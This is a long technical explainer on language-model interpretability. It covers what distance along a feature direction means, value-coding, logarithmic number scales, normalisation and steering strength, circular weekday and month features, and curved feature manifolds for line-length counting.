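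A model can have thresholds of its own. The cat-detecting neuron in the earlier example had a threshold of 0.8, but another neuron could read the same direction with a threshold of 0.3. To find such thresholds, a researcher would have to raise the reading in small steps and see where later neurons or the output begin to respond. An SAE's cut-off can't replace this test, because the SAE's training doesn't take into account what later layers do with the activations.

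## What distance along a direction measures

Suppose two texts are both well above any reasonable cut-off for "cat", one with a reading of 3 and the other with a reading of 6. The second text may be more strongly about cats. If the direction encodes a quantity, such as the number of cats, the second text may contain more of them. Or the model may simply be more certain that there is a cat, because the first text mentions only whiskers and a litter tray. The phrase "the feature is more active" could describe all three. (Some small recurrent networks even use magnitude to store the order of items in a list.)

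To find out which one a direction measures, a researcher can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

A researcher testing for strength needs a measure of it that does not come from the activation. In the 2024 updates that contain Olah's note, Anthropic researchers asked Claude to rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a concept was to a passage, based on how often the passage mentioned it and how central it was. They used the ratings to study how often SAE entries miss a concept, but such ratings could also test strength. If the reading measures strength, it should rise with the rating, and adding the feature's vector should make the model write more about cats without changing the number of cats it describes.

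To test whether distance along the direction measures a value, such as the number of cats, a researcher can compare texts that mention one, two or three cats with equal emphasis. The reading should change with the number but stay the same when a text repeats that number. Steering along the direction should change the model's answer to "How many cats are there?" by an amount that matches the change in the reading.

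A researcher can test whether distance along a direction measures confidence by varying the evidence while keeping the topic and the correct answer the same. If it does, the distance should predict how much probability the model gives to its own answer. Steering along the direction should change that probability without changing the most likely answer.

A logistic probe converts its reading to a probability, but this probability doesn't measure the model's confidence. The earlier probe for French, with w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −3, gave the activation (3, 4) a probability of 0.86. Multiplying w and b by 3 raises this to 0.995 without changing the activation or the boundary between French and English. If a flat boundary separates the training texts perfectly, scaling up its w and b always improves the fit to the labels, so the probabilities depend on when training stops and how heavily it penalises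 large weights.

### Doubling the vector for 1900

Suppose a model represents years along a line, with 1900 at (1, 0) and 2000 at (2, 0). A linear probe can recover the year exactly as 1800 plus 100 times the first coordinate. But doubling the vector for 1900 gives the vector for 2000, not a stronger representation of 1900. The model therefore doesn't meet one of Olah's two conditions for a linear representation, that scaling a vector changes the intensity of what it represents.

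Addition fails too. If a text mentions both years and the model adds their vectors, the sum is (3, 0), which the probe decodes as 2100. The zero vector also can't indicate that no year is mentioned, because the probe decodes it as 1800.

Olah allows a bias to shift the zero point, but shifting it along the line does not help. If the zero point is at (1, 0), the vector for 1950 is (0.5, 0), and doubling it gives 2000 again. The zero point has to lie off the line. Measured from (1.5, −1), for example, 1900 is (−0.5, 1) and 2000 is (0.5, 1). Each year then has its own direction, so its vector could get longer without pointing to another year. This takes two dimensions, like the circle of weekdays earlier, and the model would have to place more emphatic mentions of 1900 further out along the ray for 1900.

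### Value-coding

Prieto and colleagues call a feature value-coding if a dot product plus a constant recovers a real-valued variable, such as an angle or a coordinate. They contrast value-coding features with presence-coding features, which are yes-or-no properties that a linear classifier can detect. The years above are value-coding, and "this token is the word cat" is presence-coding.

A small network that learned the relative positions of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver, illustrates value-coding. The network received a learned vector for each of two cities and had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Linear probes predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probes' training data with an average R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the mean scores 0. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data,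 so this result could not come from some cities appearing together more often.

The network also used these coordinates. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the two directions for the coordinates, accuracy was still 93.2%. When they removed those directions and kept everything else, it fell to 22.4%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. The task was designed to reward learning coordinates, so the experiment shows that networks can use value-coding but not how common it is in language models.

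The definition of value-coding does not by itself separate value from intensity, because how joyful a text is can also be a real number that a probe recovers. The two differ in what zero and doubling mean. A joy reading of zero means that there is no joy, and twice the reading can mean twice as much of it. A year variable has no such zero, since each of its values is a particular year. Some variables, such as the number of cats, fit both descriptions. Zero means that there are no cats, and doubling the vector for one cat could correctly give the vector for two.

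### Places and dates in language models

The best-known evidence that language models encode quantities this way is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of places, works and other entities through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They fitted linear probes to predict dates or latitude and longitude from these activations, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

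Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, reanalysed two of their datasets with the 7-billion-parameter model. After filtering, the datasets contained 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States. Modell searched for the functions of the release year that a linear probe could predict best, instead of choosing the year itself as the target. Some of these functions were easier to predict than the year. Five of them together roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Many of the 32 best functions of location picked out individual states.

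A successful probe for the year does not show that the year is the only or main quantity the model represents linearly. The activations for different years follow a curve, as do those for different numbers of characters in a line of text. Modell steered the model's answers about release dates towards chosen years by adding vectors that followed the curve for years.

Readings in the middle of the range are also ambiguous. When the activation contains no information about a song's release year, a regression that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average. If the average release year is 1990, a reading of 1990 could mean that the model associates the song with 1990 or that the song was not in its training data. Checking whether the model can state the year separates the two cases.

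### Whether number scales are linear or compressed

The numbers 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1,000 and 1,010 on a linear scale, but as far apart as 1,000 and 2,000 on a logarithmic scale. Recent studies differ on which scale language models use.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave models prompts that repeated numbers, such as "7=7, 98=98, 1004=", and recorded the activation at the last equals sign. They grouped the numbers around powers of ten and measured how the gaps between neighbouring groups changed along a single direction. Each gap would be 10 times the previous one on a linear scale and the same size on a logarithmic scale. Gaps that shrink as the numbers grow mean stronger compression than on a logarithmic scale.

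The direction came from one of two methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) uses the values to find a direction along which the activations vary with them. The table shows the factor for each model, at the layer where each method worked best.

| Model | Factor with PCA | Factor with PLS |
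|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, most models' number scales looked roughly logarithmic or more compressed, although the numbers were not in a clear order in Llama 3.1. With PLS, every scale looked less compressed, but only Mistral's factor was near or above 10, and that estimate was very uncertain. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that supervised probes can hide the compression. They apply this conclusion to a 2024 study in which Heinzerling and Inui edited numeric properties along directions found with PLS. AlQuabeh and colleagues think such edits may show that the order is right over a small range but miss the shape of the whole scale.

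The two methods need not contradict each other. Suppose the activation for a number x is (log₁₀ x, x/1000). The first coordinate gives a logarithmic scale and the second a linear one, so the scale depends on the direction.

How well a linear probe fits also depends on the range of values. If the scale were purely logarithmic, a linear probe that was correct at 1900 and 2000 would be wrong by only about 0.6 years at 1950, but one that was correct at 1 and 1,000 would read 32 as roughly 500. A good linear probe for years is therefore almost no evidence against a logarithmic scale.

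Larger numbers are also longer, which could produce some of the compression. AlQuabeh and colleagues tested random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers. In Pythia, these strings also fell roughly in order, with a factor of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers. But a single direction captured 31% of the variance for numbers and only 16% for letters.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared distances between whole activations and found more consistent compression. The main experiment tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, as well as on durations and physical distances. A logarithmic scale fitted better than a linear one for every model, type of quantity and layer in the second half of the network (96 combinations). At the best layers of Llama, differences in the logarithm explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distances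 between numbers, while ordinary differences explained 14% to 32%. The number of digits explained much less of the pattern than the logarithm did.

Cacioli argues that a smooth compressed scale is compatible with *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, a 2025 study that used linear probes, because such a scale is nearly linear over short stretches. A probe can also succeed because it has many weights. Cacioli's own probe fitted the 26 numbers perfectly at every layer, as expected in 4,096 dimensions.

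The compressed scale seems to have little to do with how the models compare numbers. At layer 5 of Llama, moving activations along the probe's direction changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. Cacioli notes that later layers might still use the information in ways that moving along one direction does not affect.

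Durations in different units also lacked a common scale, as did physical distances. The activations for two different durations in the same unit were more similar than those for equal durations in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes". Both models performed at chance when asked which of two durations was longer, perhaps because they could not convert the units. A direction that orders durations in seconds may therefore fail on durations in minutes.

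### Normalisation removes overall length

In most current language models, each attention module and MLP receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the entries first. With RMSNorm, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13) before the learned weights are applied, so the next component receives the same input in both cases.

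Lengthening one feature's vector still has an effect, because it changes that feature's share of the total. Suppose the first number of an activation encodes a year and the second contains everything else. The table shows the effect of increasing the first number while the second stays at 2.

| Activation | Year after RMSNorm | Everything else after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.63 | 1.26 |
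| (2, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (10, 2) | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| (20, 2) | 1.41 | 0.14 |

Doubling the length of the year's vector from 1 to 2 raises its normalised reading by about 60%. Doubling it from 10 to 20 raises the reading by only about 1%, but halves the normalised size of everything else. The same year gives different readings in different contexts. If everything else has length 4 instead of 2, the first row's reading falls from 0.63 to 0.34. A later component that depends on the exact year has to correct for this, for example by comparing the reading with another that normalisation scales by the same factor.

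The residual stream itself keeps its length. A very long steering vector dominates the sum because later components still add outputs of limited size. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that if researchers add the vector at every token and the steering coefficient grows without limit, the scores for the next word come to depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt.

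### How the effect of steering changes with the coefficient

Even before normalisation dominates, doubling the coefficient does not double the effect on a word's probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model without normalisation, in which steering changes each word's score by the coefficient α times a number fixed for that word. Suppose the next word is "table" with probability 90%, "happy" with 9% and "ecstatic" with 1%, and steering towards joy adds nothing to the score of "table", α to that of "happy" and 2α to that of "ecstatic".

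| α | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 57% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% | 99.6% |

The total probability of joyful words follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off near 100%. The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because that of "ecstatic" grows faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most words rise and then fall in this way, and that words outside the target concept peak at lower coefficients than words within it.

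They found similar curves in eleven language models, steering with differences in means for 12 concepts, including joy, evil and medicine. For each coefficient, they generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. The share of answers with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases, because punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down.

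Taimeskhanov and colleagues also measured how well the steered models predicted a million tokens of ordinary web text. The cross-entropy loss was lowest near α = 0, rose on both sides and levelled off at very large coefficients. Their theory predicts that, near zero, the added loss grows with the square of the coefficient, so doubling a small coefficient would quadruple the added loss. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that cross-entropy also rose at higher coefficients in Qwen3.6-27B under uniform steering.

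The useful range also differs between directions. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B with 100 SAE entries related to refusal. They tried eight coefficients from 0.25 to 20 for each entry and recorded the smallest that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. At layer 20, this threshold was 2 for 23 entries, 3 for 39, 5 for 25 and 10 for one. The other 12 entries did not produce that increase at any coefficient tried. The researchers discarded about 24% of the outputs at this layer as degenerate. Their keyword test detected only 57.5% of refusals, so the true thresholds may be lower.

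Entries whose decoder vectors had many close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with one entry also moves the activation along its neighbours' directions, which helps if the neighbours also promote refusal. If so, the coefficient measures how far the researchers moved the activation, but not how much of one feature they added.

A coefficient that works on average can still fail on a particular text. Braun cites earlier studies in which the same steering vector had little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory predicts that the peak of each word's bump depends on context, so the best coefficient varies between prompts.

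### A unit, a zero and a range

Besides the direction itself, a researcher has to specify a unit, a zero and a range for the magnitude along it to have a meaning. In the example of years on a line, the unit is 100 years per step, the zero is the year 1800, and the range is from 1 to 2, the interval for which the example gives the model's years. Without the range, the same formula would give the year 4800 for the point (30, 0).

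The unit can be a ratio rather than a fixed amount. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trains a probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number, so an increase of 1 in the reading means the number doubles. The researcher chose this unit by choosing the target. To test whether the model also uses the direction this way, the researcher would need to raise the reading by 1 from several starting points and check whether the model's answer doubles each time.

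For intensity, the affine measure described earlier sets the zero and the unit. The range should end at the strongest readings that ordinary texts produce, unless experiments show that the model responds the same way beyond them.

The range of coefficients used for steering should be based on their effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest coefficient at which the text stays coherent and still depends on the prompt. Below that limit, a researcher can choose the coefficient that produces the concept most often without raising cross-entropy by more than a fixed amount. To judge the size of the change, readers need to know the coefficient, the length of the steering vector, and the typical length of the activations at that layer.

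## Features that need more than one dimension

One dimension is enough for a quantity that can only go up or down. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, and language models represent them on a circle, which takes two dimensions. But any two directions in activation space span a plane, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether a plane contains one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features.

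Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose such a rule. This is a later version of the paper that prompted Olah's note, and the longer title makes clear that it disputes only the claim of one dimension. Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function that turns each text in some set into a list of numbers. The feature is reducible if you can rotate and shift the axes so that the list splits into two parts in either of these ways:

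- The parts are independent, so knowing one tells you nothing about the other.
- The parts do not always occur together. In some share of the texts one part is always zero, and these texts do not overlap with the rest.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts. If a model gives each dog breed its own direction, the breeds are parts that never occur together, because a text about a poodle leaves the other breeds' directions at zero.

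Whether two directions count as a single irreducible feature depends on the texts as well as the model. Across a whole country, a town's latitude may do little to predict its longitude. But if the texts mention only towns along a curved coastline, each coordinate helps to predict the other, so the same two directions would count as one irreducible feature. Engels and colleagues list their definition's reliance on statistics alone among its limits.

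### Two indices

Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts across all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. A low index means the feature is easy to separate.

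The mixture index is the largest share of texts that fit into a thin band around a line. For a feature f in a plane, it is the highest share of texts, over all vectors v and constants c, for which

|v · f + c| < ε × √(average of (v · f + c)²).

Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. A high index means that many texts barely use one direction. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes, gives the example of a plane in which 60% of texts use mainly one axis and 40% use mainly the other. If v points along the second axis, its dot product is close to zero for 60% of the texts, so the index is about 0.6.

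A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. If places are spread evenly over a square map, the mixture index is about 0.11, which is low enough to rule out parts that never occur together. But the separability index is 0, so latitude and longitude are two features.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 360/7, or about 51, degrees further round a circle of radius 1.

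| Day | Angle | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

No single direction puts the days in order. Along (0, 1), the readings rise from Saturday to Wednesday and then fall, so Thursday lands between Monday and Tuesday. Along (1, 0), Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading. Other directions have the same problem, because readings that rise on one side of the circle must fall on the other. A direction can put at most five consecutive days in order.

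Yet a separate probe can pick out each day. The reading x along (1, 0) is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. The other six days have similar probes along their own directions. The days are therefore linearly separable, but they are not linearly accessible in the sense of Garg and colleagues, because any dot product plus a constant meant to give 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day will be wrong by at least 0.4 on some day. One ReLU neuron can remove this error, since ReLU((x − 0.62)/0.38) is 1 for Monday and practically 0 for the other days.

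The definition of a feature as a direction can describe the week as seven features, one for each day ("is Monday", "is Tuesday" and so on). Each activation is then a sum of seven representation vectors weighted by the features' values, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. This description leaves out the cyclic order. If the model swapped the directions for Tuesday and Friday, the same seven features with the same values would still satisfy the definition. The order appears only in the angles between the directions, which the definition does not constrain. One could also describe the week with two value-coding directions, for the cosine and the sine of the day's angle, but that leaves out that the pair always lies on a circle.

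Arranging the days of the week in a circle could help a model add days. To move two days ahead, it can rotate the activation by about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. If the seven days had unrelated directions, it would have to learn the result for each day separately.

If all seven days are equally common, this circle has a separability index of 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day. Its mixture index is 2/7, or 0.29, because a thin band can contain two of the days but not three. Seven isolated points are strictly still a mixture, because the coordinate perpendicular to a line through Thursday and Friday is constant for those two days. If texts filled the circle evenly, it would not be a mixture, and its mixture index would be lower, about 0.22. This is one reason it matters whether anything lies between the days.

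Engels and colleagues extend the definition of a linear representation to multidimensional features by writing the activation as V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …. Each fᵢ is a short list of numbers instead of a single value, and each matrix Vᵢ places that list in its own subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others. They prove that the number of subspaces that fit still grows exponentially with the size of the layer, but the growth rate they can guarantee for planes is only a quarter of the rate for single directions. If that guarantee is close to the true limit, models would benefit greatly from using as few dimensions per feature as possible.

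### Searching for circles with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can only learn directions, but Engels and colleagues use groups of its directions to find planes. An SAE with two dictionary entries for a circle would have to use both for most points. With more entries, it can place them all around the circle and use only the few nearest to each point, which lowers the sparsity penalty. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten entries on an artificial circle, the entries spread out around it, with no natural choice of directions.

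Neighbouring entries on a circle have similar directions, so researchers can find them by clustering. In the example with seven days, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62. Linking every pair of entries with a cosine above 0.5 connects each day to the next, which puts all seven in one cluster. After clustering, Engels and colleagues rebuilt the activations using only the entries in one cluster and examined the result along its leading principal components.

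Engels and colleagues applied the method to about 25,000 SAE entries for layer 7 of GPT-2 small, which they divided into 1,000 clusters. They inspected about 500 by hand and found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. Most clusters had a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4, according to *Notes on Geometry Papers*. When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 by a combination of the two indices, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The months ranked 105th when the indices were combined in another way.

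In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected about 2,000 clusters from layer 8 and found the weekdays and months again, but no other clearly irreducible features that they could interpret. They do not know whether this is because such features are rare, because most have more than two dimensions, or because the method misses them. The study's evidence for multidimensional features therefore comes almost entirely from calendar terms.

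### Changing the day in calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They asked 49 questions about weekdays and 144 about months.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

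GPT-2 did no better than guessing, although it has the circles, so a circle does not imply that the model can calculate with it.

In the other two models, they recorded the activations at the word for the starting day or month. They reduced these activations to their first five principal components and fitted a linear map from those five numbers to a point on a circle, with one position for each day or month. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they moved the activation's point to Thursday's position on the circle. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts, so the model could not recover the original day from elsewhere in the activation.

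In the early layers, this intervention changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, and it usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral. They concluded from the answers that the angle encodes the day.

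The plane they found with the SAE also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it made the new answer's score on average 2.01 higher than the old one's (odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the new answer), compared with 2.58 (about 13 to 1) for the circle fitted to the prompts. When they used the same planes in layer 6, the SAE plane gave a difference of 2.32 and the fitted one had practically no effect. Because the SAE plane worked in both layers, it is less likely to be an accident of fitting.

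These experiments show that the models use the information about the starting day in the plane, but not that they use the cyclic order. If later layers had seven neurons, one for each day, like the ReLU neuron for Monday above, moving the activation from Monday's position to Thursday's would switch off the Monday neuron and switch on the Thursday neuron. The answer would change in the same way, even if the model had memorised every result separately. Each neuron would also respond to a range of angles around its own day, so the sweep over other positions doesn't show that the models use the cyclic order either.

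Mistral's mistakes suggest that it uses some kind of order. In 17 of its 19 wrong answers about months, it named the month just before the right one. But a model that converts months to numbers and adds them could make the same mistakes.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B converts months to numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 in ordinary base 10, then maps the sum, 14, to February. Transplanting activations from plain addition prompts into prompts about months changes the answers predictably. The model represents the starting month on a circle and returns to a circle for the answer in late layers, but it does not add by rotating around one. Engels and colleagues tested a different version of Llama. Still, their result is compatible with this mechanism, because moving the point on the circle changes which number the model starts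 from. The mechanism does weaken their stronger claim that the circle is the fundamental unit of the computation.

### Every point on the circle as a ray

In his note for Anthropic, Olah treats every point on the circle, including those between the seven days, as a ray from the origin. Length again represents intensity, so meaning can change only with angle. If every intensity falls towards zero, the circle shrinks towards a point.

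The structures Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 roughly fit this description. The first principal component of each calendar cluster seemed to measure intensity, and the circle's radius grew along it, so they suggest thinking of the whole structure as a cone.

Olah describes a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so probing and steering with single directions can work even if the underlying feature is a circle. For example, if the circle represents the days of the week, a researcher who looks only for Monday will find Monday's ray. But nothing about the circle makes the ray at 0 degrees more of a feature than the one at 10 degrees, and if every ray counted, the circle would contain infinitely many features.

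He also asks when a circle is more than a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together, and suggests continuity as evidence. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a single feature with a continuous range of values. If the positions between the days had no meaning, seven rays, one for each day, would be enough.

### What lies between the days

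Engels and colleagues tested this with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They plotted the activations from layer 30 of Mistral in the plane of the seven weekdays. Activations for the early phrases lay closer to the previous day, and those for the late phrases lay closer to the next. In the Mistral SAE, they also found that "winter" activated a region between December and January, and that "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday.

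A more detailed test gives less support to a continuous circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) used the sentence "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 different hours and all seven days. The time of day mostly varied along a separate principal component, and 96% of the variance in the weekday plane was between days. The time also shifted the activations towards neighbouring days, but the paper reports that these shifts were small and not causal.

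The paper also used prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days. As the stated confidence became more balanced, the activations moved inwards along one day's ray, and as the prompt increasingly favoured the other day, they moved outwards along that day's ray. They did not fill the arc between the two rays. This fits Olah's account of intensity well, since lower confidence in Monday gives a shorter vector. But the result suggests that the weekday plane holds seven meaningful rays rather than a continuous range of times.

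### Circles from correlated words

A circle can also arise in a network whose task does not require it to treat the months as a single variable. Prieto and colleagues' small network compresses lists of words from Wikipedia, with each month as a separate yes-or-no input. It performs no calendar arithmetic and receives no information about word order. When plotted, its representation vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

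The order of the months comes from the data. "January" appears in the same passages as "February" and "December" more often than it appears with "August". Plotting the original lists along their first two principal components gave the same circle, with no network involved. A network with fewer dimensions than words fits them in by letting related words share directions, so it reproduces this pattern.

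The arrangement of features depends on how many dimensions are available. Prieto and colleagues trained simpler networks on twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, a network with a ReLU arranged them in opposite pairs. With twelve, each feature had its own orthogonal direction and the circle disappeared. In the networks trained on real text, the months' structure also disappeared as the number of dimensions increased, while the structure of the first ten Roman numerals persisted at higher numbers of dimensions.

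The experiment shows that a circle of months is not enough evidence for a two-dimensional variable. Compression could also explain why "winter" falls between December and January, because in the small network "Christmas" and "summer" also lined up with the months they occur with. But the experiment does not show that compression alone produces the circles in language models, since those models also have to predict words that depend on the order of the months.

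*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle mathematically. It starts from the observation that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so in a table of these frequencies each row is the previous row shifted by one month. Multiplying such a table by the list cos 0°, cos 30°, cos 60° and so on, with one number per month, returns the same list times a constant. For example, if each month occurred once with each of its two neighbours and never with any other month, the constant would be 2 cos 30°, or about 1.73. The corresponding list of sines has the same constant. Lists that vary more quickly around the year have smaller constants, so a model that compresses the table keeps this cosine and sine first. Each month's cosine and sine values place it on a circle.

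*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends this reasoning to other symmetries. Its theory also accounts for how large language models represent objects in the night sky as points on a sphere, so some of these structures need three dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues found that the geometry remains when sentences mentioning two months together are removed. They prove that this robustness is expected if an underlying variable controls the statistics. Time of year could be such a variable, because words like "snow" and "beach" indicate the season even in sentences that mention only one month. This complicates the dispute, because the correlations may come from a single cyclic variable in the world. A model could get the circle from word statistics and still learn to use it as one variable.

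### Rebuilding the calendar from twelve SAE entries

Peng and colleagues argue that circles are compatible with their theory of atomic features. If the features' values contain all the information in an activation, those values alone should reproduce the geometry. They ran the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" through the Gemini embedding model and its largest SAE, and chose twelve entries related to months. They kept only the entries' values, twelve numbers for each date, and discarded their directions. The main principal components of these values reproduced the date geometry of the original embeddings.

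This result rules out the explanation that the calendar order exists only in the angles between the SAE's directions. The entries' values must overlap between months, because if each entry were 1 in its own month and 0 in all others, every pair of months would be equally far apart and the values would contain no calendar order.

But overlapping values do not show that the months are twelve separate features. The SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on an artificial circle would produce the same pattern, since each point on the circle activates a few neighbouring entries. An SAE can turn one continuous variable into a set of overlapping values, and those values will then contain the circle. Peng and colleagues also chose the twelve entries by inspection and did not change the activations to see what the model uses.

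### Observations that would separate the two readings

Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether a structure matches how often the words occur together. They trained another network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so with twelve numbers 8 + 6 gives 2. As in their experiment with cities, the data contained no correlations to copy, yet the network arranged the numbers in circles. Accuracy was 94% when they kept only the directions for these circles and 3% when they removed those directions. This network learned circles because they were useful for the task.

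The test works for artificial data, but it cannot distinguish between the two explanations for real calendar words. These words occur together in a cyclic pattern and are also used in cyclic calculations, so both explanations predict a circle. Training a language model on invented calendars could separate the explanations. The words of one calendar would never occur near each other or share any context that reveals their order, but the model would have to count forwards and backwards with them. The words of another would occur together in a cycle, but no task would depend on their order. If only the second calendar produced a circle, correlation would be the better explanation.

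Even if the circle came from correlations, the model might still use it as a single variable. To test this, researchers would have to move activations to points between the named days, for example to 26 degrees, halfway between Monday and Tuesday, while keeping their length the same. If the model uses the angle as a continuous time, its answers should match those for a time around midnight, such as when it calculates the hours left until Wednesday noon. If it uses seven separate features, it should split its probability between the answers for Monday and Tuesday, or switch from one to the other at some angle, but never answer as it would for a time in between.

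The results of *Spokes, not a Ring* favour separate features for weekdays, because activations from ordinary sentences rarely fall between the days. Months could be different, since a date such as 31 January has a natural place near February. Researchers could test this by moving that date's activation a little further round the circle and checking whether the model's answer changes by a few days or stays the same until it jumps to another month.

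## Quantities stored along curves

Some quantities that a language model tracks have many more values than the seven days of the week. When a model continues text with a fixed line width, such as an old email or a court ruling, it has to predict where the lines break. This requires the number of characters in the current line, the document's line width and the length of the next word. The model's input is a list of tokens and includes none of these numbers.

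In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

One prompt has lines of at most 50 characters, and its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make the line 51 characters long, so the model predicts a line break. When the atomic number is changed to 50, "tin" fits and the model writes it.

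### An accurate linear probe on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe that predicted the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, the typical error would be about 5 characters. One might conclude from this fit that the model stores the count along a line.

They then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count, which gave 150 points. It took six principal components to account for 95% of the variance between these points, whereas one would account for all of it if they lay on a line. The points follow a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. Researchers call such a curve a feature manifold. The count alone specifies a position on the curve, but the curve bends through a six-dimensional subspace.

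The probe succeeded because a curve can advance steadily in one direction while it bends in others. Take 150 evenly spaced points on half a circle of radius 1, from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The best linear probe for a point's place in the sequence uses only the first coordinate, and its R² also happens to be 0.985. But the probe's output is a poor guide to distance along the curve. Neighboring points are all equally far apart, yet the first coordinate changes by 0.021 between neighbors near the middle and by only 0.0002 between the first two points.

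Karkada and colleagues found something similar in word vectors for calendar years. Each principal component rises and falls like a wave as the year increases. A linear probe can still recover the year by adding several waves together, and each additional wave makes it more precise.

### Why one dimension is too few and 150 are too many

Suppose a model stored the count on a line through the origin, with equal steps between neighbouring counts. The steps would have to be large enough for 41 and 42 to be distinguishable despite noise, and the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Normalisation would also bring the large counts closer together. If the rest of the activation is orthogonal to the line and 10 steps long, the activations for counts of 1 and 2 are 5.6 degrees apart, while those for 149 and 150 are 0.03 degrees apart.

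The model could instead give each count its own orthogonal direction. This would take 150 dimensions for one quantity, and the vector for 41 would be no more similar to the vector for 42 than to the one for 140. A small counting error would then produce a completely different vector.

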